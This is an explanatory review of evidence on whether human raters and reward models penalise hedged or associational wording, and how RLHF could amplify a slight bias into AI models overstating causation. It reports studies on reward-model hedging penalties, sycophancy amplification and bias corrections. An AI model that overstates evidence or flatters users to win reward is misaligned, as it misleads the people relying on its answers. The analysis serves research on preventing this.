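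The students gave 628 reasons for their decisions. They mentioned the appeal of the topic 87 times and the size of the audience 72 times, but the strength of the relationship or the need for further research only 38 times. They cited these last two reasons more often when rejecting weakly worded releases (21 times) than strongly worded ones (11 times), so a few students may have marked down cautious wording. With 29 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest preference for strong wording. The weak versions used both "may" and "linked to", so the experiment also can't show whether any such preference was for causal claims or for certainty.

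### When uncertainty puts people off

Research on social media is less reassuring, at least about certainty. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score the uncertainty of 2.16 million posts about research findings on Twitter (now X). Among posts by the same person, those worded one standard deviation more uncertainly got about 4% fewer reposts. The less certain findings may also have been less interesting, so this doesn't prove that the wording put people off.

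The team then ran an experiment with 292 people and ten findings. ChatGPT had written a certain and an uncertain version of each finding. Participants were less willing to share the uncertain versions, trusted them less and expected other people to find them less interesting. The effect was small for sharing, at about 0.22 standard deviations, and larger for trust, at 0.39.

The two versions in each pair differed much more than most careful and careless answers would. In one version, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" protein absorption, while in the other it "suggests" that the probiotic "might potentially enhance" it. Both versions make a causal claim, but ChatGPT exaggerated the confidence of one and the doubt of the other. There was no plainly worded version for comparison, so it is unclear whether people liked the confidence or disliked the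 doubt. The result is therefore not direct evidence that people prefer "lowers" to "is associated with lower", but it suggests that a heavily hedged answer could be rated lower.

The questions also differed. Bott and colleagues asked participants how interesting they found a story, whereas participants in the ChatGPT experiment judged whether to pass a story on and how others would receive it. People may be interested in a tentative finding that they wouldn't recommend to friends.

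### From choosing stories to choosing answers

This evidence counts against a strong general preference for causal overstatement. If replacing "linked to" with "reduces" made a report much more attractive, the British coverage studies or the mock newsroom would probably have shown it. A mild preference is harder to rule out, and it could matter more in crowd ratings than in the news because of how raters work.

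Reporters compare releases about different subjects, and a good subject easily outweighs a verb. A rater compares two answers to the same question, so the subject no longer separates them. Suppose causal wording raises people's liking for a text by a small amount d, measured in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between a person's liking for one text and for the other. If liking follows a normal distribution, the chance of choosing the causal text is:

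P(causal text chosen) = Φ(d / √(2(1 − ρ)))

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If d is 0.1 and the two texts are unrelated (ρ = 0), people would choose the causal one about 53 times in 100. If the two are nearly identical (ρ = 0.9), they would choose it about 59 times. These inputs are invented, but they show that an effect too small to notice in separate ratings could become visible in matched pairs. When answers also differ in length, examples and tone, ρ falls and much of this preference disappears.

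Reporters can also rewrite what they receive. In the British studies, 16% to 18% of stories were exaggerated even when the press release was not. That may be one reason why caution in a release reduces coverage so little. Raters have to judge an answer as written, so cautious wording could hurt an answer's ratings more than it hurts a release's coverage.

People also usually come to a chatbot with a question. Someone who asks whether breakfast helps with depression may feel that "breakfast is associated with lower depression" avoids the question, even though it would be informative to a newspaper reader, while "eating breakfast lowers depression" sounds like a yes. None of these studies gave participants a question they wanted answered, so they could have missed this source of appeal.

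Other differences favour careful answers. Preference raters judge which answer is better, not which is more exciting, and some have instructions to check facts. Seeing both wordings side by side may also prompt them to ask which one the research supports. Reporters probably have a stronger motive than raters to favour bold claims, because newsrooms need readers and a rater gains nothing from an exciting answer.

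## How raters treat hedged answers in existing preference data

Records of preference raters' choices bear more directly on the question than studies of news readers do. Several teams have searched these records for signs that raters dislike uncertainty, but they looked at hedges, tone and directness, not causal wording.

### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, collected expressions of certainty and uncertainty from the answers that nine language models gave to multiple-choice questions in 2023. They found 105 hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and 76 strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain". They then measured how often each kind appeared in four preference datasets used to train an open reward model.

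| Share of texts containing | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both differences are statistically significant but small. About 53% of the texts with a hedge lost their comparison (5.02 / (5.02 + 4.47)), as did 52% of those with a strengthener.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the kinds of text directly. Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones, which had neither hedges nor strengtheners, and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. It isn't clear whether these are relative percentages or percentage points, but either way a hedged text would beat a plain one roughly 46 to 48 times in 100. Plain texts also won 9% more often than strengthened ones. These figures don't fit together well. If plain texts beat strengthened ones by 9% and strengthened ones beat hedged ones by 8%, plain texts should beat hedged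 ones by about 17%, not 9%. The figures may be noisy, or the comparisons may involve different kinds of text.

Zhou and colleagues treat all four datasets as human judgments. Two came from OpenAI, one containing answers from its WebGPT model and the other containing summaries. The third was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. The name of the fourth, "Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise", suggests that language models wrote the texts and perhaps also decided which was better. If the chosen texts in that dataset came from a stronger model, a gap in hedging could reflect how the two models write rather than what raters prefer. The published rates combine all four datasets, so the penalty for hedging among human raters alone could be larger or smaller.

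Raters may also have had good reason to reject hedged texts. When Zhou and colleagues tested the nine models, answers with hedges were correct 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with strengtheners. If hedged answers in the preference data were also less accurate, some raters may have rejected them because of their errors rather than their hedging.

### Why a penalty on hedges differs from a reward for confidence

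The four datasets fit a penalty on hedges better than a reward for confidence. A penalty on hedges would give "Eating breakfast lowers depression" an advantage over "Eating breakfast may lower depression", but adding "definitely" to the first sentence would help only if raters rewarded confidence. In the datasets, strengtheners like "definitely" did slightly worse than plain wording. The reward model trained on the same data also scored hedged openings lowest.

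Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that strengtheners add so little because plain statements already sound confident. Twenty-five people saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the beginning of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". They decided whether to rely on the system's answer or look up the capital later. They relied on strengthened answers nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones about as often, but when the answer was hedged, they chose to look up the capital about 90% of the time.

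"Is associated with" contains no hedge, so a model could avoid a penalty on hedges by writing "Eating breakfast is associated with lower depression", which is both firm and correct. But it could also drop the "may" from "Eating breakfast may lower depression", which produces the overstated answer. A penalty on hedges could therefore lead to causal overstatement even if raters had no preference for causal claims, depending on which claim the model originally hedged.

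Zhou and colleagues classified texts only by the certainty they expressed. They would have classed both firm breakfast answers as plain text, so their work does not directly show which one raters prefer.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Raters may also favour a confident answer because they miss its mistakes. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with five language models, which wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. It varied their tone with instructions that raters couldn't see. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if the model didn't know the topic. Another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Other instructions made the language simpler or more complex.

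The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of crowd workers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error and used their own judgments as the expert standard, though they acknowledge that these judgments were not strictly unbiased.

Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a special instruction, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowd workers thought the cautious answers contained more errors than the uninstructed ones. If raters overlook plain factual errors in an assertive answer, they may also overlook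 an unsupported causal claim, which is harder to check.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that raters' general impressions affect their judgment of facts. The researchers sometimes showed crowd workers an answer the model had written for a different request. The workers marked these answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts separately from the request. Similarly, a rater who dislikes the tone of "may be associated with lower depression" might doubt the claim itself.

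Answers that people rated as more assertive also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest ratings. This may not show that raters dislike caution, because the instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% of answers without a special instruction to 24%. In the earlier experiment, refusal lowered quality ratings more than any other type of error, and much more than factual errors did.

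Hosking and colleagues removed refusals before comparing error counts and say that including them wouldn't change the conclusions much, so the finding about missed errors is fairly secure. The correlation between assertiveness and quality is harder to interpret, since refusals may contribute to it and people may call an answer assertive because it is good. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of the effect is difficult to determine.

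The instructions were meant to vary how certain the answers sounded, not the type of relation they claimed. They also changed the answers' length and how often the models refused. They may have changed how often the models made causal claims, but the researchers didn't measure this. The results suggest that raters would be less likely to prefer an answer about breakfast if it were cautious throughout, but they can't separate the effect of a single "may" from the effect of a shorter or less helpful answer.

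### Features that predict choices in seven datasets

Zhou and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues decided in advance what to look for. Movva and colleagues instead used software to find the most common differences between paired answers, and then checked which ones predicted raters' choices. The method has several steps:

1. An OpenAI model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
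2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few learned features, summarises the difference. It learns 32 features for each dataset and uses about four of them per pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a short phrase. A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results correlate with the feature.
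4. A regression estimates how well the feature predicts raters' choices once length is taken into account.

The regression has the form

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βD + γL)

Here σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry formula. D is 1 if answer A has more of the feature and 0 if answer B does, and L is the difference in length. The regression estimates α, β and γ from the pairs that differ on the feature. A positive β means that raters tend to choose the answer with more of the feature. Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate, in percentage points. A change of −14 means roughly that the answer with more of the feature wins 43 times in 100 and the other wins 57.

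Four of the datasets are Arena votes, Reddit preferences, HH-RLHF and PRISM. In PRISM, people talked with models about values and controversial subjects. A fifth, Community Alignment, used the same instructions as PRISM, but with answers written to express different values. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tulu 3, an openly released model. Movva and colleagues don't say who labelled these two, which makes them weaker evidence about human raters.

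The first table lists the features that concern hedging, uncertainty or definiteness. The last column shows how many pairs differed on each feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers or hypotheticals | −21 | 22% |
| Arena | Clarifying questions, context or caveats before the answer | −4 | 11% |
| Arena | Neutral or noncommittal reply that doesn't engage | −2 | 6% |
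| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct, specific answer | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | No personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Unequivocal yes | +3 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
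| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Reddit | Cautionary and corrective advice | 0 | 11% |
| Reddit | Cautious alternatives instead of specific products or bold actions | −4 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Definitive answer or guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Hedging and tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 | 12% |
| Tulu 3 | Terse answer without elaboration, disclaimers or alternatives | −9 | 24% |

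The second table gives the features related to directness, detail and evidence, with the change in win rate in brackets.

| Dataset | Features |
|---|---|
| Arena | Creative content without disclaimers or commentary (+5); direct content without pleasantries (+5); structured detail with examples and tools (+3); brief reply without explanation (−1); immediate answer without clarifying questions (−3); task-focused answer without commentary or reframing (−6); one-sentence refusal (−8); any refusal (−31) |
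| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7); substantive advice (+6); specific details, suggestions or resources (+6); no generic request to "tell me more" (+4); clarifying question instead of information (+3); clarifying question when the request is unclear (0); no actionable advice (−2); apology, refusal or pleasantry instead of substance (−3); engagement instead of deflection (−4) |
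| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment (+44); substantive information on abortion (+11); one side's arguments only (0); concrete suggestions (−1); follow-up question (−5); little information on Israel and Palestine (−18); only the word "yes" (−32) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36); actionable steps instead of advice on mindset (+17); cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details (−25) |
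| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31); long explanation or anecdote (+29); direct, relevant answer (+8); no measurements, exact data or links (+7); recommendation with reasons (+4); recommendation without reasons (+3); direct answer that doesn't defer or challenge the premise (+1); concrete advice (0); no real-world references or anecdotes (−3); no books or resources (−6); no follow-up questions (−9); detailed explanation over several sentences (−10) |
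| PKU-SafeRLHF | Specific tactic or example (+1); brief reply without explanation (−28) |
| Tulu 3 | Direct, relevant answer (+41); clarifying question when information is missing (+4); statements about being an AI and its limitations (−20); yes or no without explanation (−21) |

The smaller figures may be due to chance. Only 7 of Arena's 22 features predicted choices reliably after correction for the number of tests, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment. Some features also overlap or conflict. On Reddit, for example, both concise advice and long explanations did well.

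Across the datasets, raters clearly prefer answers that address the question, but they respond less consistently to caution. Arena voters marked down cautious framing heavily, while in PRISM answers with definitive opinions lost more often than neutral or uncertain ones. PRISM is the clearest case of raters favouring caution, but its raters also disliked answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering, or that took no position at all. They seem to have wanted substantive, balanced answers. PKU-SafeRLHF is weak evidence that raters liked caution, because it shows a slight advantage for hedging (+3) but a larger one for definitive answers over hedging or refusing (+9).

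The subject probably explains some of the contrast, since a definitive opinion on abortion can seem partisan while a definitive answer about breakfast may just seem helpful. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, but kept doubtful cases. The remaining data may therefore include few questions like the one about breakfast and depression.

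Many features combine hedging with a failure to answer. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model, the feature that best matched one about avoiding a substantive answer was described as deflecting the question through confusion or lack of knowledge. That description would fit "I'm not sure what you mean" but not "Eating breakfast may lower depression", which answers the question. The 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF is therefore probably larger than the penalty for adding "may" to a complete answer.

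None of the features listed for the seven datasets mentions causal claims, correlation or study design. This doesn't show that raters ignore them, because the method describes each dataset with a few dozen common differences, and changing one verb in a long answer would barely affect the embedding. Finding pairs that differ in causal wording would take a targeted search.

Movva and colleagues also stress that their features predict choices but may not cause them. Cautiously framed answers might lose on Arena partly because weaker models give them more often. The regression adjusts for length but not for accuracy or general quality, so caution may not explain all of the −21 points.

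### Experiments with uncertain advice

Experiments on advice suggest that people dislike some ways of expressing uncertainty but not others. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. The studies used forecasts about stocks, sports and weather, according to LSJ's *confident advisers valued over certain ones*. In nine studies, participants received advice, made their own forecast and rated the advice's quality. In the other two, they chose between two advisers.

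The researchers distinguished an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. An adviser could sound confident or say they were "not sure". The advice could be certain, or give a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were "not sure", but they didn't rate uncertain advice lower than certain advice. When they chose between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

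Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes one exception: participants disliked it when confident-seeming advisers qualified their advice with "probably". This matters for model answers because "probably" is closer to an everyday hedge than a numerical range is. In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that adding a confidence interval to a numerical estimate tended to make people more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own. The effect went in this direction in all but one study, but it was not always statistically significant.

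These findings may not conflict with the preference data. Zhou and colleagues looked for hedges including "I'm not sure", which also counted against advisers. Several features that Movva and colleagues found describe answers that avoid the question, whereas an adviser who gives a range still provides a usable forecast.

People may be more tolerant of uncertainty about the future than about facts. In a talk, Rude (2023) asked whether the kind of uncertainty people perceive could explain why studies of uncertain advice disagree. Nobody knows tomorrow's stock prices, so an adviser who gives a range can look competent. A chatbot user may assume that somebody knows whether breakfast helps with depression, and take a hedge as a sign that the chatbot doesn't know.

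Raters may also differ in how they judge hedged answers. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. The effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation was highly certain. Raters who work quickly may have little time to reflect.

The 2018 studies varied confidence and certainty but not whether advice claimed a cause or an association. They are most relevant to how a chatbot might explain the limits of the breakfast survey. "I'm not sure, but eating breakfast may lower depression" expresses doubt about the speaker's knowledge, while a caveat about the survey's design states a limit of the evidence. If the results for forecasts carry over, raters would probably mind the caveat less than "I'm not sure", though neither contains the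 numbers that made some of the advisers' forecasts precise.

### Whether "associated with" sounds like a hedge

Together, these studies suggest that raters would slightly favour a claim stated with more certainty, whether or not the claim is causal. They would prefer "lowers depression" to "may lower depression", and "is associated with lower depression" to "may be associated with lower depression".

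Raters choosing between "is associated with lower" and "may lower" could favour the first, which is more careful and fits the survey. Adams and colleagues found that readers judge such phrases to be about equally causal, so the choice might depend on the hedge "may". If raters penalise hedges, they would then be more likely to pick the associational answer.

When raters choose between "lowers" and "is associated with lower", the result depends partly on how they read the second phrase. Raters who read it as a plain statement about a pattern would not penalize it as a hedge, but some may read it as a cautious causal claim. If "is associated with lower" received the full penalty that Zhou and colleagues found for hedges, it would win about 46 to 48 times in 100. The 14-point penalty from HH-RLHF would lower that to about 43, but that penalty was measured partly on answers that avoided the question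 altogether. Dislike of hedges alone would therefore probably give "lowers" only a small advantage. The advantage could be larger if raters also like the causal claim itself or find it a more direct answer to the question.

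## How a small preference among raters can grow in training

If raters treated "is associated with" as a hedge, the penalty for hedging that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data would lead them to choose "Eating breakfast lowers depression" over the associational answer about 52 to 54 times in 100. Even a preference this slight can greatly change what a model writes, because developers train the model to produce answers that score well, not to match the raters' percentages.

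### From a 53% preference to a 77% share

Suppose raters choose the causal answer 53 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that best fits those choices is ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 in favour of the causal answer.

Collecting more choices would not remove this gap. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions may shift raters' choices, and offers a plan for testing the idea. Its argument about averaging applies to any bias. Errors that vary independently around a stable preference tend to average out, but a consistent bias in one direction does not, even if every rater works alone. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the raters' percentage is about 1.6 points, so a result of 53% could still come from an even split. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.5 points, and the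 same result would be hard to attribute to chance.

Developers then adjust the language model to maximise a combination of two things, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write in the standard form:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the penalty for moving. Without a penalty, the ideal model would give only the highest-scoring answer to each question. With one, the best compromise is:

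new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still add up to one. That adjustment cancels out when comparing two answers, which leaves a simple rule for the odds:

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the causal answer by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A model that wrote the causal answer half the time before training would write it about 77% of the time afterward, as the odds rise from 1:1 to 3.3:1.

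The gap is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so dividing it by β is equivalent to raising those odds to the power 1/β. At β = 1, a model that started at 50% would end at 53%, the same as the raters. At β = 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. The table shows the result for other values of β, with the raters' preference held at 53%.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Causal share, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
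|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% | 53% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 12% | 56% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 27% | 77% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 55% | 92% | 99% |

Training changes a behaviour little if the starting model almost never shows it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. It shows that the change in a behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's share of the starting model's answers. If the starting model wrote the causal breakfast answer only 1% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would raise that to about 3%.

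### Where the calculation can fail

The example assumes that the reward model learned a gap of 0.12. It could learn a smaller gap, because one verb is easy to miss in a long answer, or a larger one, if it associates the verb with some other quality that raters liked. The scale of the rewards also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models. On one benchmark, the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers was 2.8 points for one model and 20 for another. A β of 0.1 would therefore have very different effects in different projects.

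The two answers must also differ only in the verb. In practice, a model can write many causal and many associational answers, and their rewards vary. Shapira and colleagues show that in that case the share of causal answers rises only if they have the higher average of exp(reward/β), which gives great weight to the highest-reward answers in each group. The average reward determines whether the share rises or falls only when training pressure is weak.

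Suppose every causal answer scores 0.12, while one in ten associational answers is excellent and scores 0.45, and the rest score −0.05. The associational answers average zero, so the causal ones have the same 0.12 average advantage as before. Yet at β = 0.1, the average of exp(reward/β) is about 3.3 for the causal answers and 9.5 for the associational ones. A model that initially gave causal answers 50% of the time would give them only 26% of the time after training. Training could therefore preserve careful wording despite a mild bias among raters if the best associational answers were good enough in other ways.

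Training may also stop well before it reaches the optimum. Shapira and colleagues note that common training algorithms come close to the optimum only when they run nearly to completion on a sufficiently flexible model. Stopping early would usually leave the causal share between 50% and 77%.

Some developers skip this kind of training and use best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the answers differ only in the verb, the size of the gap between their scores doesn't matter. A causal answer is picked whenever at least one of the N is causal, so with four answers and a starting share of 50%, the causal share rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. When the answers also differ in quality, the verb affects the choice only if their scores are otherwise close.

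Raters may prefer causal wording for good reasons on some questions, such as those about smoking and lung cancer. If the reward model learns from many such choices to score causal wording higher in general, it could also do so on questions where the evidence is too weak to support it, such as those about the effects of breakfast. Overstatement could then grow in training even if raters had no bias towards it.

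### How reward models score hedged answers

Measurements on real reward models show that they can penalise hedges heavily. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, trained on the four preference datasets they had examined. They gave it 183 questions about capital cities, each with the opening of an answer, and used 30 common openings in all. The average scores were:

| Opening of the answer | Average score |
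|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Strengthened, such as "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Hedged, such as "I think it's" | −1.86 |

The gap between plain and hedged openings is 5.89. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large predicts that raters would choose the plain version more than 99 times in 100. In the training data, they chose plain texts over hedged ones only slightly more than half the time. The comparison is rough because the training data contained long texts that differed in many ways, while the test used bare openings that differed only in how certain they sounded. Raters might also react more strongly to bare openings than to long texts.

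The reward model's scores also don't simply follow how confident an answer sounds. People in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on strengthened and plain answers about equally, but the model scored strengthened openings more than three points lower.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models before and after RLHF. When they asked GPT-3 and Llama 2 models to express their certainty, the versions without RLHF used more hedges than strengtheners, and the versions with RLHF did the reverse. This could have happened even if raters don't reward strengtheners, because the prompts discouraged plain answers and the OpenAssistant reward model scored strengtheners above hedges. This is only a possible explanation, since the companies that built these language models used their own reward models.

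Fein and colleagues retested the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. On questions about school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, they checked whether each reward model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one. Then they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer only. Accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, the benchmark leader scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged incorrect one 26.5% of the time.

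Some preference for plain answers is reasonable, because a plain correct answer should score at least as well as a hedged one if the reward model can tell that it is correct. But the reward models often went wrong by penalizing a hedge more than they rewarded being correct. In most of the tests, they also scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, when the hedge should have raised the score. Fein and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the same pairs, so their results show a strong penalty for hedging but not how much of it came from raters.

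### Human choices and reward scores on the same edits

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) directly compares people with reward models on five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the results to undo the change, so that both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

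People slightly disliked versions that exaggerated the five features, while a strong reward model tended to favour them. The correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the preference for jargon in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the one with jargon won 54.4% of the time, close to the 53% in the breakfast example. The reward models trained on this data had a much stronger preference. The researchers suggest that reward models turn such slight patterns into shortcuts. People may also have noticed jargon more easily in the edited pairs, where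 little else differed. The training data also mixes several collections, so its raters may have had different tastes from the people in the experiment.

The five features don't include causal wording, and vagueness here means making many unspecific claims, not hedging. But one of the paper's examples shows that an edit can change a causal claim by accident. When an answer about exercise was rewritten to make it longer, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health" became a long sentence saying that people "may experience" better heart function. If many of the longer versions also gained a "may", part of the measured response to length was a response to hedging.

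### Correcting the reward model

Developers can try to remove a bias from the reward model before it reaches the language model. Fein and colleagues do this without retraining:

1. They run the reward model on pairs of answers that are identical except for "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and record its activations, the list of numbers it computes just before the final score.
2. They average the activations for the hedged answers and for the plain ones, and take the difference. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging.
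3. For any new answer with activations h, they subtract the part that lies along that direction, h − (p · h)p, and compute the score from what remains.

The correction removed nearly all of the penalty. The table shows by how many percentage points hedging a correct answer reduced accuracy before and after the correction. It also shows each model's accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Drop before | Drop after | RewardBench 2 before | RewardBench 2 after |
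|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 26.4% | 24.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 89.4% | 89.3% |

The corrected models still scored plain correct answers above hedged ones when they had initially ranked the answers correctly. When they had ranked them wrongly, they usually favoured the hedged version, as a good reward model should. But most of these tests used questions with a known answer, and the researchers didn't train a language model on the corrected scores for hedging.

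Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained reward models on added examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include one, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often people and reward models favoured the exaggerated versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the new examples made them favour the features too little.

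Correcting one problem can also cause another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for long answers. At the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers point out that penalising length discourages hedging.

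It could discourage associational wording for the same reason. "Is associated with lower" has three more words than "lowers". At the largest penalty in this experiment, 8 points per 100 tokens, three extra tokens would lower an answer's score by 0.24 points. That is twice the gap in the breakfast example, although the two reward scales may not be comparable. A developer trying only to shorten answers could therefore make their wording more causal.

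Tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such side effects, because training changes the answers the model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can do equally well on a fixed test for two starting models, yet succeed with one and fail with the other. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as accuracy.

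### Whether a correction for hedging would reach causal verbs

None of these teams tested causal wording, so the effect of their corrections on "lowers" and "is associated with lower" is a matter of inference. Fein and colleagues' method makes the question fairly precise. Suppose the reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of its activations, with weights w, and let d be the difference between the activations for the two breakfast answers. The score gap is w · d before the correction, and afterwards it is:

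w · d − (p · d)(w · p)

The correction changes the gap only if p · d is not zero, meaning that the reward model represents the difference between the two verbs partly as a difference in hedging. If it represents "is associated with" as a cautious way of saying "causes", as some readers seem to understand it, the correction would remove part of the advantage of "lowers". If it represents the two phrases as different claims made with equal certainty, the gap would stay the same. Anyone with an open reward model could measure this using a few hundred matched pairs.

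Even in the second case, the correction would give a model less to gain from dropping the "may" in "may lower depression".

Removing a new direction built from pairs such as "lowers" and "is associated with lower" would take away the reward for causal wording everywhere, including in answers about smoking, where such wording is right. Fein and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with sycophancy, since agreeing with a user is good when the user is right. On one group of reasoning questions, removing the direction for agreement from Skywork-Qwen-8B cut its agreement with users' wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also cut agreement with correct suggestions, on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

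Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective remedy for sycophancy, using the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with false beliefs from becoming more common than in the starting model. In the breakfast example, the equivalent penalty would subtract 0.12 from the causal answer's score, holding its share at 50%. The penalty would apply only to questions where the evidence is weak, so someone would have to identify those questions. It also would not reduce any overstatement already present in the starting model.

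Retraining on added examples could teach the distinction if the examples included both kinds of question, with the associational answer preferred for breakfast and the causal answer preferred for smoking. But a reward model usually receives only the question and the answer. Unless that text describes the evidence, the model would have to rely on its earlier training to identify which causal claims are well supported, and it might learn only which topics call for caution. Zhou and colleagues warn that changing labels to offset a bias against hedges could introduce new, unnoticed biases.

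Successfully correcting the verb might also shift the overstatement to other parts of the answer, such as the blood-sugar explanation or advice to start eating breakfast, so a test of the correction would need to examine the whole answer.

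## How often model answers overstate causation, and why

If training on raters' choices teaches models to present associations as causes, models should often overstate causation. Several studies have found that they do, at least in summaries and headlines. This doesn't show that raters are responsible, because models also learn from scientific papers and news stories that overstate causation, and users often ask for simple answers.

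### Causal claims in summaries and headlines

Isch and colleagues, who tested how readers summarise abstracts, gave the same abstracts to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. According to Silicon Canals, 99.3% of its summaries made causal claims when the abstract had its original causal wording, and 89.8% still did when the abstract used only associational wording.

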